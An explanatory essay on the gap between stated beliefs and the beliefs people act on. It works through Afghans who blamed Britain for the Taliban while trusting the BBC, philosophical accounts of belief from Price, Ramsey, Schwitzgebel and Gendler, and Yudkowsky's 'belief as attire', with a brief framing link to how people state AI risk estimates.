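# Stated belief and action-guiding belief: how people act on risk estimates they do not fully endorse

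## Afghans who blamed Britain and relied on the BBC

A stated belief is what a person says they believe, and an action-guiding belief is what they treat as true or likely when they make choices. The two usually match. A woman who says the last bus leaves at eleven and puts her coat on at ten to eleven is acting on the belief she states. But people sometimes profess claims they never use in any decision, and sometimes base decisions on claims they would not endorse.

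A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is more than twice as likely as a dry day. A person endorses a claim or a number when they judge, on reflection, that it is their own view. Someone who says "70 per cent" to a pollster without thinking and takes it back a minute later has stated a credence without endorsing it.

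The difference between stated and action-guiding belief matters to anyone who has to judge a danger from what other people say about it. When AI researchers, company heads or officials state a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, a listener may wonder whether they plan their own lives around that number or a different one. The war in Afghanistan provides an older example, unrelated to technology, of people who said one thing about Britain and seemed to act as if they believed another.

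### What Martin heard in Helmand

Mike Martin, a captain in the Territorial Army (Britain's part-time reserve), served for two years in Afghanistan and became fluent in Pashto, the language of the south. The Ministry of Defence then sponsored him to write a doctorate on what had gone wrong for British troops in Helmand province. He interviewed Helmandis in Pashto and tried to understand the war from their side, going back to 1978, as he explained in The World's *No one in the West understood what the war in Afghanistan* (2014). He resigned his commission to publish the doctorate as a book, *An Intimate War*.

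Sources differ on how many interviews Martin did for *An Intimate War*. The page for the book on the website of Hurst, its publisher, gives 150 interviews. The Daily Times review, *Why the West shall never win Afghanistan*, gives 85 interviewees, most in Helmand and some in London, which is compatible with 150 interviews if Martin saw some people more than once. James Meek's review in the London Review of Books gives 250 people.

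Many of these people told Martin that Britain was secretly behind the Taliban. Some had built a theory of regional politics on the fact that Pakistan had backed the Taliban. Pakistan received British aid, and its officers used British-style titles and kept up British regimental customs. Some of Martin's interviewees concluded that Britain had never really given up control of Pakistan, and that the Taliban therefore worked for Britain. Meek reports that Helmandis thought Britain wanted to punish their province and that the Americans were trying to stop it. Jensen (2014), in another review of the book, says the theory was that the two allies were fighting a proxy war, in which Britain hoped to regain its position as a colonial power.

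Helmandis had reasons to think this way. Britain had invaded Afghanistan in 1839 and again in 1878, and Helmandis still celebrate the battle of Maiwand, where the province's two dominant tribes joined forces and beat a British army in 1880. When British troops arrived in 2006 and bombs began to fall within weeks, many people assumed that the British had come back for revenge. Helmandis also thought the British were very cunning. According to Meek, they nicknamed the Taliban commander Mullah Dadullah "the lame Englishman" because he had one leg and was devious.

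The theory also explained things that otherwise made no sense. British officers tried to contact men everybody knew were Taliban leaders. British forces backed one local strongman while American special forces supplied his worst enemy. Martin, quoted in Daily Times, says Helmandis took the failure to seal the border with Pakistan as a lack of British resolve and suspected bad intentions. His own explanation is that the British "were more ignorant (and more stretched) than they could have imagined". Helmandis considered ignorance as an explanation but thought it less likely.

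Martin also reports, without connecting the two observations, that nearly all his interviewees were regular listeners to the BBC World Service, which they used as a reliable source of news from elsewhere. How could someone believe that Britain was sending fighters into his own district and still rely on a British broadcaster? One answer is that he did not believe it. On this view, people professed the theory when it helped them seem well informed, as it might in front of a visiting researcher, and turned on the radio when they needed to find something out.

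That answer is an inference from two facts, and Martin does not make it. Meek and Jensen draw lessons about armies and intelligence from the book, but neither applies it to AI. Any comparison with people who estimate AI risk is therefore an analogy, and it can be no stronger than the evidence about the Afghans.

### Whether the suspicious and the listeners were the same people

Plenty of evidence shows that Afghans listened to the BBC, from well before the British deployment to well after it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Afghan rebels need the BBC* gives a first-hand account of rebel tribesmen sitting in a tent in April 1980, a few months into the Soviet occupation, while their leader, a 23-year-old student, searched the dial for the BBC's Persian news. State radio offered no real alternative. *Radio, Politics and Trust in Afghanistan*, a social history of broadcasting, describes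 how successive communist governments after 1978 destroyed what little standing the national station had, and a substantial majority of the audience moved to the BBC.

By the 1990s, Afghans were timing their evening prayers and dinner so as not to miss the BBC news, according to Rahimullah Yusufzai, the BBC's correspondent in Peshawar, who spoke to McGirk (1996) for *A signal for truth*. Yusufzai also passed on a story from a rebel commander nicknamed "the Wrestler". When the Wrestler and his fellow commanders hit a Russian tank, they did not quite believe they had done it until they heard it on the BBC.

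BBC (2001) is the most useful report for distinguishing what people said from what they did. In it, Najiba Kasraee, a journalist in the broadcaster's Pashto service, said that during fighting between mujahedin factions people had turned on the radio to learn whether it was safe to go outside. The service also announced a three-day ceasefire so that parents could take their children to be vaccinated. A family that leaves the house because of such an announcement is risking its safety on the BBC being right.

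The *Afghanistan Media Survey* covered all 34 provinces in January 2008, when British troops had been fighting in Helmand for well over a year. It found that 57% of adults had listened to BBC radio in the past week and 75% had heard it at some time. Ninety per cent of BBC listeners felt they could trust its information. The BBC still had an audience after the Taliban retook the country. Its report *In rural Afghanistan, a family welcomes Taliban rule* describes the reporters' Taliban escort in Helmand's capital watching BBC Pashto on his phone.

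Some of this testimony comes from people with an interest in it, since Kasraee and Yusufzai both worked for the BBC, as did whoever supplied the figure of more than 60% daily listeners that the BBC printed in 2001. But the survey and the account of the American reporter in the tent also indicate a large audience, so broadcasters are unlikely to have invented it.

Suspicion of Britain is just as easy to find outside Martin's book. In *The country where the British are blamed for everything*, Auliya Atrafi recalls growing up in Afghanistan with the idea that Britain was behind every evil in the country. He later became a BBC reporter, and when he asked an old tribal chief from the east about the Islamic State group, the chief told him it was all a game between the Americans, the British and Pakistan's intelligence agency. Alim Remtulla's *Kabuli Conversations* describes how, eight years into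 the war, conversations in Kabul between Afghans and Westerners tended to end with the Westerner denying that his government was supporting the Taliban.

However, no one seems to have asked a representative group of Afghans both whether they listen to the BBC and whether they think Britain backs the Taliban. The 2008 surveyors' summary gives opinions of the BBC but not of the British state, and Atrafi and Remtulla report conversations but no percentages. If a share *L* of Afghans listens to the BBC every week and a share *S* says that Britain backs the Taliban, then the share who do both is at least *L* + *S* − 1, and may be no larger. With *L* at 0.57, more than 43% of Afghans would have to say this about Britain before any overlap was certain. Below that level, the two groups could, on these numbers alone, be entirely different people.

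Nearly all of Martin's interviewees, by contrast, listened to the BBC. If 95% listened and 40% professed the theory (both figures are invented, since Martin's reviewers give none), then at least 35% of the group did both, which is nearly everyone who professed it. The puzzle about Helmand therefore rests on Martin's remark, and the national evidence only makes that remark easier to believe. His interviewees were also not a cross-section of the province. Meek points out that elders, fighters, policemen and drug barons fill the book and that women are silent in it.

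The two accounts also differ in time and place. Kasraee's story about people checking the radio before going out belongs to the factional fighting of earlier years, and she does not say where it happened. Martin's interviewees were talking about a war in which Britain was a combatant. Someone could trust a foreign broadcaster about a battle between their neighbours but trust it much less about one involving its own country's army.

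### Four readings

The puzzle assumes that a hostile power would not run an honest news service, and nobody in Helmand had to accept that. Such a power might run one because accurate news attracts an audience, which is useful to have. A British businessman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor praised the BBC as his country's "best foreign policy instrument". The same article mentions high officials in the region who sometimes condemned the BBC's broadcasts as lies and at other times cited them to prove a point. The BBC also had real ties to the British state. *Broadcasting to Afghanistan* (Torfeh and Sreberny, 2010) examines the Foreign Office's role in the history of the Pashto service, and the tension between impartial news and broadcasts meant to further development. An Afghan who thought the British exceptionally cunning could easily have believed that they would run a truthful radio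 station.

A listener can believe that Britain backs the Taliban and still have good reason to rely on the BBC. Suppose his credence in the theory is 0.8, and he wants to know what Iran intends to do about the water supply, a subject on which he thinks the British have little reason to lie. He judges that a BBC report on it would be accurate with probability 0.90 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false. His overall confidence in the report is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.91.

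Now suppose the report is about British conduct in Helmand, and he thinks it has a 0.3 chance of being accurate if the theory is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false. He should then give it an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42, so he would do better not to rely on it. These figures are made up, but they illustrate a prediction that someone who sincerely holds the theory and thinks consistently should trust the BBC about Iran and discount it about Britain. Martin's remark that people relied on the BBC for news of the outside world fits this prediction. It would be much harder to explain, without supposing some insincerity, why someone accepted BBC reports of British troops fighting the Taliban but still said that Britain ran the Taliban.

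One suggestion is that people professed the theory insincerely, for social reasons. Claiming to know who is really behind the war makes a person look well connected, and Martin was a foreigner with a notebook who had served in Afghanistan with the British army. Helmandis had told foreigners false things for gain. *An Incompetent War* (Vlachonikolis, 2014) recounts that when American special forces offered bounties for members of the Taliban, people denounced neighbours they had quarrelled with and watched them leave for Guantánamo. Vlachonikolis served alongside Martin and says that the picture of the province in Martin's book matches what he saw.

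A false denunciation brought money and removed an enemy, but it is less clear what anyone gained by telling Martin that Britain backed the Taliban. A man who wanted to impress him could have described the local feuds accurately, since Martin had come to learn about them. Perhaps men who knew little about the feuds offered the theory so that they would still be interviewed, but this would explain only some cases, since many of his interviewees had been fighting in those feuds for years.

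Atrafi's conversations are evidence against the narrowest version of this reading, that people were performing for Westerners. The old chief was speaking to a fellow Afghan, though one who worked for the BBC. When Atrafi asked what the foreign powers could gain, the chief answered, "They plan 50 years ahead," and said that ordinary people were not meant to understand. He argued that the Americans had brought down the Taliban government in a week, so they must be able to deal with a few insurgents in the mountains. Remtulla heard much the same reasoning in Kabul, where the suggested motives included minerals and military bases close to Iran, Russia and China. He adds that the rumours of Western money reaching the Taliban were, in some cases, not far from the truth. People who give reasons when challenged seem more likely to endorse a claim than to be repeating a slogan. They could still be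 enjoying the chance to appear well informed, though, and Afghans can do that with one another as well as with foreigners.

A story that Meek retells from Martin's book is the best evidence that the theory was more than performance. British soldiers, unaware that a man was a "Taliban" commander, gave him a card entitling him to compensation for damage to his house. He took it as a sign that the British had recruited him. British troops later searched the house courteously and failed to find his hidden Kalashnikov, which strengthened his conviction. He was waiting for the British to contact him when their special forces killed him. His men held on to the theory and decided that the Americans had killed him because he was working for the British.

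Meek says that Helmandis "widely and sincerely believed" the theory, but their sincerity is in dispute, so his word is weaker evidence than the commander's behaviour. That behaviour is limited evidence too, because the commander only waited, which had no disadvantage that he could see at the time, and the story reached Martin after the commander was dead. Still, a person who privately thought the theory absurd would have had no reason to expect a visit from British paymasters, and it is difficult to see whom the commander's men were trying to impress with their account of his death.

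A third possibility is that people in Helmand were unsure and hedged, as they had done before. Local leaders changed the label they fought under as patrons came and went. Meek describes one family chief, Nasim Akhundzada, who fought as a member of one mujahedin party, took money from the communist secret police to attack that party's rival, and sent his opium to be processed in laboratories the rival ran in Iran.

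Expected value can explain how someone unsure of the theory could behave as Martin recorded. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a villager gives the theory a credence of 0.3. He knows who is laying bombs on the road and wonders whether to tell a British patrol. If Britain is not behind the Taliban, the road becomes safer, which he values at 10. If it is, the Taliban will hear his name, which he values at −100. The expected value of telling is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100), or −23, against 0 for saying nothing. So he says nothing, and an observer would think he was convinced of the theory. The same man loses nothing by listening to the evening news, and he may learn of a ceasefire.

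This villager has a single middling credence that Britain is behind the Taliban, but he acts in one setting as if it were true and in another as if Britain's broadcaster were a friend. He may sound more certain to an interviewer than he is. People rarely answer a question about a war with "three chances in ten", and a flat warning about the British is safer to pass on to a neighbour. This reading does not require him to be insincere or confused. Its weakness is that it fits almost any combination of words and actions, and nobody asked Martin's interviewees how confident they were.

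On the fourth reading, these people may have had two attitudes rather than one, and both count as beliefs. They used the theory about Britain to decide whom to blame and to explain what the war was about, and they relied on the BBC to decide whether to go out. The two attitudes also responded differently to evidence. The Wrestler's fellow commanders let the radio overrule, or at least confirm, what they had seen, whereas the dead commander's men took the strongest possible evidence against their theory as further support for it. A defender of this reading can say that the question "did they really believe it?" has no single answer, because people used one belief to interpret the war and the other to decide whether it was safe to cross a street. The obvious objection is that this gives up too early. If the theory were true, it would have had practical consequences for anyone living beside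 a British base, and it is fair to ask whether the people who professed it took those into account.

Of the four explanations, the one that best resolves the puzzle and requires the fewest assumptions is that a hostile state can broadcast accurate news. It explains why people might listen to the BBC whatever they thought of Britain. It does not show that they meant what they said about Britain. The only direct evidence that they did comes from the commander and his men. Martin's interviewees need not all have had the same reason, and some may well have been showing off while others were hedging.

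### Saying and acting

Statement and conduct can combine in four ways. The table gives an everyday example of each.

| | Acts on the claim | Ignores the claim when acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts the claim** | A man says that the ice on the pond is thin, and he walks round it. | A man says that the corner restaurant poisons its customers, and he eats there every Friday. |
| **Denies the claim** | A woman says that thirteen is not an unlucky number, and she pays extra to avoid seat 13. | A woman says that horoscopes predict nothing, and she never reads hers. |

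The table leaves out people who keep quiet, and it doesn't show differences of degree. The woman with the airline ticket may think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the number matters, and that a small fee is worth paying to stop wondering about it.

The Afghan case involves two claims that need to be placed in the table separately. The claim that BBC news is accurate belongs in the top left cell for most listeners, because they told surveyors in 2008 that they trusted the service and they also tuned in to it. The claim that Britain was behind the Taliban belongs in the top row, because people asserted it, but the column is uncertain. Listening to the BBC counts as ignoring this claim only if a Britain that backed the Taliban would also broadcast false news about everything else.

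Fighting the British does not count as acting on the theory about Pakistan either, because Helmandis had reasons to fight whether or not they believed it. The Independent's *Ex-Territorial Army Captain whose critical book on Helmand was blocked* reports Martin's view that attacks and airstrikes which flattened towns and villages quickly made people hate the British more than the Taliban.

The commander with the compensation card belongs in the top left cell, because he is the only person in these accounts whose conduct makes sense only if he thought the theory was true or at least likely. Martin's other interviewees differ from the man in the restaurant, though they are easy to confuse with him. The man in the restaurant has no excuse, because poison in the food is a reason not to eat it whatever else he thinks. A Helmandi who suspected Britain had a reason to doubt what the BBC said about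 Britain, but much less reason to doubt what it said about Iran.

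## Do words or conduct decide what a person believes?

The man who accuses a restaurant of poisoning people still eats there every Friday. Whether he believes what he says depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think people believe whatever they sincerely judge to be true. Others think a belief is a general way of acting and reacting, and that a person can sincerely affirm something without fully believing it.

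### From inner assent to readiness to act

Philosophers used to treat believing as an event in the mind. John Locke and John Henry Newman described it as an act of assenting to a claim. David Hume thought people believe a claim when it comes to mind with a certain force or solidity. The philosopher H. H. Price called these views the occurrence analysis. In *The Dispositional Analysis*, a lecture published by the Gifford Archives, he compared them with the theory that replaced them.

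On the occurrence analysis, people find out what they believe by considering a claim and noticing whether they assent to it. Everyone else has to ask them or guess from their conduct. A person who lies when asked still knows what he believes.

However, people keep their beliefs while they are thinking of other things. Price had believed for many years that Rome dates from 753 BC, but he had not spent those years assenting to it. If believing were only an event, he would have stopped believing it every time he fell asleep. Defenders of the occurrence analysis therefore had to allow that "believe" often describes a disposition, such as a tendency to assent whenever the question comes up. Supporters of the dispositional analysis argued that the word always describes a disposition.

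A disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A rubber band is elastic if it would spring back when stretched, even if nobody ever stretches it. If beliefs are dispositions, people can't discover their own beliefs just by looking inward. They have to generalise from what they have done and felt, much as they slowly learn that they are timid or that they tend to blame others. They can be wrong about what they believe, and a friend may know their beliefs better than they do.

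On the simplest account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act as if it were true. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defended a version of this account in the 1930s. Price objected that it is hard to say what "as if" means here. Most people who believe that Vladivostok is a large town act just as they would if it were a village, because they never go there. A man who believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one for breakfast because he mistakes it for a mushroom. People act on a claim only when they believe that it bears on what they are doing. But a definition of belief that had to include this condition would be circular, because it would use belief to explain belief.

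Price avoided this problem with an idea from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. On this view, when people come to believe something, they add it to a stock of premises they are ready to use when deciding what to do. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded may arrive early, cycle, or set off much sooner on foot. Which he does depends on his other premises. This view also makes sense of a habit that Price describes in the first person. He may tell himself that he is quite sure a friend will return a valuable book, and still write his name and address inside it before lending it.

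In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that a strong belief is a strong feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is right but is not sure. He could cross the fields to ask someone he sees there, and the surer he is of the road, the shorter the detour he will make.

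Suppose that reaching the right place is worth *r* to him and reaching the wrong place is worth *w*, and that *c* is the cost of the longest detour he would make. If he asks, and gets a reliable answer, he ends up with *r* − *c*. If he just carries on, and his credence that the road is right is *p*, his expected value is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. For the longest detour worth making, these two amounts are equal, which gives

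*p* = 1 − *c*/(*r* − *w*)

A traveller thinks he is on the right road but could cross a field to ask someone. If reaching the right place is worth 100 to him, reaching the wrong place is worth 0, and he would give up at most 20 to ask, then his credence that he is on the right road is 0.8. He might say he is certain of the road, but he would not cross a field to check if he were.

Ramsey later dropped the psychological reading of such numbers in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. He treated the probabilities as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is expected value measured by the person's own preferences. On that reading, it is less clear that the 0.8 measures anything in the traveller's mind.

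Price had a further objection to defining belief by action. He believed, because geologists said so, that dry land once joined Britain to the Continent, and he had never acted on that belief. A defender of the definition can reply that he would have acted on it if an occasion had arisen. But the occasion never came, and on this view mere words don't count as evidence, so nobody could find out that he held the belief. Price thought it obvious that he did. He argued that people want to know how things are as well as to succeed in what they do, and that many of their beliefs serve only the first wish. So a claim about something remote can express a sincere belief even if no action ever follows from it.

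### Daniel and the working poor

No conduct supported or contradicted Price's belief about the land bridge. It is harder to decide what people believe when they sincerely affirm a claim but live as if it were false. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, uses "intellectualism" for the view that endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke, for example, held that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes the claim it expresses. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues for what he calls pragmatism, the rival view that fully believing something also requires living accordingly.

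His main example is an invented graduate student named Daniel. Daniel says that cleaners, farm labourers and kitchen staff deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He feels no doubt about this, argues for it passionately with his right-leaning uncle, and tips generously. He tries to be nice to people in low-paid work, but his efforts are forced and sometimes condescending. He steps aside in the hallway for people who look successful and listens to them more carefully. If a well-dressed man interrupts a poorly dressed customer in a shop, Daniel barely notices, but the reverse would strike him as rude. He knows or suspects all this about himself.

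Intellectualists say that Daniel believes the working poor deserve equal respect, and that his manners have some other cause, such as habit. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "he believes it" nor "he does not" is accurate. On his view, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to say, do, feel and assume various things, and Daniel has only some of them. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he compares such cases to a computer that is stable except after printing. He would call it stable if his son wanted to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. Similarly, someone who wants to know which side Daniel will take against his uncle can say that he believes in equal respect, while a cleaner who wants to know how Daniel will treat her can reasonably say that he doesn't.

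Schwitzgebel considers other descriptions of Daniel. Daniel can lecture a housekeeper about class prejudice while being disrespectful to her, so both sides of him are sometimes active at once, and his belief doesn't simply change with his surroundings. If we said instead that he believes both the claim and its opposite, Schwitzgebel argues, nobody would understand us until we explained in which respects he believed each, and that explanation would already give them the in-between description. Some philosophers divide belief into two kinds, but Schwitzgebel doubts that real cases split so neatly.

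He accepts that people can agree on the facts about Daniel without adopting his view. He thinks philosophers can choose how to use the word "belief", and that they should reserve such a central word for what matters most in the area, which in his opinion is a person's whole pattern of action and reaction. He gives three reasons.

His first reason is that the choice expresses values. Calling Daniel a believer suggests that what he would say on reflection matters more than how he treats people, and Schwitzgebel does not want to excuse Daniel, or himself, so easily. He also argues that pragmatism keeps philosophers working on the right subject. They study belief to understand knowledge and action, and both depend heavily on what people take for granted without ever putting it into words. Finally, he thinks that intellectualism makes self-assessment too comfortable, because it lets Daniel find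 out what he believes by asking himself whether the poor deserve respect, and he will like the answer. Pragmatism requires him to look at how he behaves in hallways and shops.

Intellectualists have a good reply based on how people criticise one another. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman points to absent-minded people. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed, but still drives towards it the next morning. Ben needs a reminder, and it would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him about the bridge. Likewise, Daniel does not need persuading that cleaners deserve respect, and an intellectualist can say this is because he already believes it. Schwitzgebel answers that criticism can also count against intellectualism, since Ben may well scold himself afterwards for thinking the bridge was open.

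Another reply is that philosophers could keep "belief" for what people sincerely judge and study their conduct under some other name. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would then give conduct less attention. That is a weak reason for anyone outside the profession to reject the proposal. He also admits that his own view has a drawback in ordinary conversation. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes in equal respect and Daniel answers "it's complex", he will give the wrong impression of his opinions.

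Both sides can agree about everything Daniel says and does, so their dispute is mostly about the word "believe". Someone can describe him fully by reporting his stated belief and his action-guiding belief separately. But an intellectualist also has to accept that anyone who predicted Daniel's behaviour from his words would often be wrong, even though he isn't lying or showing off to his uncle.

### Trembling on a glass floor

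Daniel's conduct might still look like evidence of a second, hidden belief. Tamar Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, explains some mismatches of this kind without assuming one. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) starts from the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, some 4,000 feet above its floor. Gendler is interested in the visitors who walk out to the middle. They believe that the walkway will hold them, but they still feel dizzy and afraid.

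She calls the other state an alief. In her standard cases, an alief consists of a representation of something, a feeling and the start of a movement, and something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three together by association. On the Skywalk, the three are the sight of a drop, fear and an impulse to step back. An alief produces behaviour directly, without having to combine with a desire as a belief does.

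Gendler argues that the visitor does not have two conflicting beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence, and more evidence that the floor is safe will not stop her trembling. She will say that the floor is safe, bet that it is, and draw conclusions from its being safe. She is not deceiving herself, since she freely admits that the floor is safe. Nor has she forgotten that it is safe, or she would do something more drastic than hesitate.

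Doubt is harder to rule out. Gendler says that nobody would willingly step onto the platform with even the slightest doubt about it. That seems too strong, because people climb mountains and ride motorcycles knowing that they might die. Her better argument is that someone could be exactly as sure of a glass bridge as of an opaque one and still shudder only on the glass.

An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gives Gendler stronger support. People watched an experimenter pour sugar from the same container into two bottles. They then chose which bottle would be labelled "sucrose, table sugar" and which "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Later they were reluctant to have a drink sweetened with sugar from the "not poison" bottle. It is not plausible that they believed this bottle held cyanide, and it was labelled as not holding any. According to Gendler, the word "cyanide"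 was enough to set off the associations. The effect was somewhat weaker than in an earlier study, in which the bottle was simply labelled as cyanide.

Price had already discussed people who avoid walking under ladders but go straight under one when they are late for a train. He called this a half-belief, which people drop when circumstances change. Gendler thinks her cases are different because the reaction persists even when the stakes rise. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross it, but she would still hesitate and shudder.

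Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler draws too sharp a line between beliefs that respond to evidence and habits that do not. Habits can adjust to new facts. When he starts parking somewhere new, he soon turns the right way out of his office without thinking. People's considered opinions on subjects they care about also often respond poorly to evidence. Jennifer Nagel raises two other problems in *Gendler on alief* (2011). First, on the Skywalk, the sight of the drop causes the fear and the fear causes the hesitation, so the best explanation may have to describe these parts separately, although Nagel allows that treating them as a bundle could still be useful. Second, Gendler's demanding standard for belief seems to leave animals with nothing but aliefs. A hungry animal and a full one may have the same information about hidden food, but only the hungry one goes to get it. Belief and desire together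 explain this easily, but aliefs are supposed to work without desire.

Other philosophers accept the examples but draw different conclusions. Albahari (2014) treats alief as a real mental category that explains less than Gendler claims. Marley-Payne (2015), in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, uses the Skywalk to argue for an action-based account of belief.

The Skywalk is an unusual mismatch, though, because the visitor walks on the floor she says is safe, and only her trembling conflicts with her words. Alief explains the trembling well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Daniel's conduct, which includes choices about whom to listen to and judgements about who is being rude. The Skywalk also shows how little fear can reveal about a person's credence, since people can tremble at something they think is almost certainly safe and presumably stay calm about something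 they think is quite likely to kill them.

### One act, several beliefs

Anyone who infers beliefs from conduct must also account for desires, because people act on both. Price, following Braithwaite, imagines a man who says that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture. One evening he notices a peculiar smell in his cellar, goes in and lights a match, and the house blows up. His neighbours conclude that he never really believed what he said about gas. The table gives three pairs of belief and desire that would each lead him to light the match. The second and third are adapted from Price.

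| What he believes | What he wants |
|---|---|
| The smell is coal gas, and coal gas does not explode. | To find the leak |
| The smell is coal gas, and coal gas explodes. | To collect the insurance on the house |
| The smell is bad drains, and coal gas explodes. | To find the blocked pipe |

The neighbours are right only about the man in the top row. The man who wants the insurance money lights the match because he believes what he said about gas. The man who smells drains believes it too, but he doesn't realise it applies to his cellar.

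The problem remains when belief comes in degrees. Suppose that finding the source of the smell is worth 1 to an innocent man, an explosion is worth −1,000 and leaving the cellar dark is worth 0. If he weighs these correctly, he lights the match only when his credence in an explosion is below 1 in 1,001. Suppose instead that the man is a fraudster, to whom an explosion is worth 50 and a match that sets nothing off is worth −1, because it wastes effort. He lights it only when his credence is above 1 in 51. An observer can infer something about the man's credence from whether he lights the match if the observer knows which man is in the cellar, but very little otherwise.

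An observer faces the same problem with Ramsey's traveller. Suppose he will accept up to 20 units of inconvenience to ask the way. If reaching the right place rather than the wrong one is worth 100 units to him, his credence is 0.8. If it is worth only 40, the same detour implies a credence of 0.5. Ramsey knew he needed a way to measure what people want before he could measure what they believe, and betting is one attempt to provide it.

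People can explain one another's behaviour because they usually know roughly what others want. They know, for example, that most people do not want their houses to explode. Observers also see more than one action. If a man moved his furniture out the day before the fire, innocent explanations are much less likely. But an action can be ambiguous even when an observer knows what someone wants. King Canute's courtiers said that he ruled the sea, so he sat on the shore and ordered the tide to go back. Price points out that Canute acted as if the courtiers' claim were true because he disbelieved it and wanted to prove them wrong.

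### Acting against one's own judgement

Inaction is weaker evidence of disbelief than it might seem, because people sometimes act against their own judgement of what is best. This is called akrasia, or weakness of will. A man who says that something is dangerous, and who plainly wants to be safe, may do nothing about it and still believe that it is dangerous.

Price describes a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, but who repeatedly stays up playing cards until half past one when he knows the next day will be heavy. To conclude that he doesn't believe what he says, an observer has to assume that he wants to work well the next day, sees how the late night will affect his work, and does what he judges best. The last assumption is false of most people at least some of the time, and the man may keep playing while thinking that he ought to be in bed.

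One could reply that he must have wanted to play cards more than he wanted the good day's work, since he went on playing. That would explain the late night by his desires, and would give no reason to think he had no belief about sleep.

Strong emotion can have a similar effect. Price suggests that the man in the cellar might have panicked at the smell and struck the match in confusion. Price thinks the phrase "losing one's head" is meant for people who believe something but fail to act on it because they are frightened, angry or astonished. The sensible conclusion is that such a man panics easily.

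If akrasia could excuse any failure to act, though, nobody could ever show that a person did not believe what they said. Schwitzgebel makes this point about excuses in general. A skater who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. In either case, his silence does not count against his belief, but there has to be some limit to the excuses an observer accepts.

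Schwitzgebel suggests where to look for that limit in a reply to a reader of his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021). The reader doubted that most people who profess belief in an angry God really hold it, because they sin without any sign of worry. Schwitzgebel answered that weak-willed people usually feel guilty when they fail, make serious plans to avoid temptation and ask their friends to help. He added that some of the sinners may expect to be forgiven. If the card player leaves his wallet at home on Mondays, or asks his partner to send him away at eleven, he is probably weak-willed. If he has played late for twenty years, has never tried to stop and isn't surprised when Tuesday goes well, he probably doesn't believe what he says about sleep.

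## Statements made to belong, to display or to persuade

A football supporter tells his friends in the pub that their team will win on Saturday. He sounds sincere and would say he meant it if they asked, but he wouldn't bet his rent on it. He says it to encourage his friends and show that he is one of them, not to report how likely he thinks a win is. Refusing to bet wouldn't show weakness of will, as it does when the man stays up playing cards, because the supporter never judged that he ought to bet.

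### The dragon in the garage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes about rationality, has tried to sort such statements into kinds. In *Belief as Attire*, he calls a belief "proper" if it controls what a person anticipates. A proper belief can still be false or irrational, as when a parent really expects prayer to cure a sick baby.

He contrasts this with a story told by the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When a neighbour asks to see it, the man says it is invisible. When the neighbour offers to listen for its breathing, the man says it is silent. The neighbour then suggests throwing flour into the air to show its outline, and the man replies that flour passes straight through it. Someone who expected a dragon would be curious about what the flour would do, but this man already knows it will land on the floor. Yudkowsky concludes that the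 man has, somewhere in his mind, an accurate picture of an empty garage.

The inference is a little hasty. A physicist who believes in neutrinos also knows beforehand that flour won't reveal them, but she can describe a detector that would. People can also invent excuses as they go, without any idea of what is in the garage. Whether the man parks his car there would be better evidence of what he believes.

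The man says there is a dragon but does not expect one. Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that the man has "belief in belief". He thinks that believing in the dragon is good or proper, and he may have persuaded himself that he does believe in it. He isn't lying, because he is reporting his own mind as he understands it, but he is mistaken about what he believes.

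A person can profess a claim without expecting anything to follow from it and without trying to convince themselves that they believe it. Yudkowsky considers this close to cheering, which is roughly what the football supporter was doing.

People sometimes use a claim as they use clothing, to show which group they belong to. Yudkowsky calls this belief as attire and takes the comparison from the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's example is the American habit of calling the hijackers of September 2001 cowards. The hijackers presumably thought of themselves as heroes, but Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who said so in an Alabama bar would seem to be taking their side, even if they only meant to describe the hijackers' view. Some of the Afghans who blamed Britain for the Taliban while relying on the BBC may also have been showing which group they belonged to.

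Yudkowsky introduced belief as attire to explain why people profess some beliefs with passion. He suspects that people who merely believe in belief have to work themselves up, whereas members of a group feel strongly about it without trying and express its beliefs with the same feeling. He admits that he is not an expert and offers no data. If he is right, a listener can't tell from a speaker's fervour whether the belief affects what the speaker expects to happen. A belief worn as attire can also be true and sincere. A biologist may accept evolution because of the fossils and also enjoy belonging to the group that accepts it.

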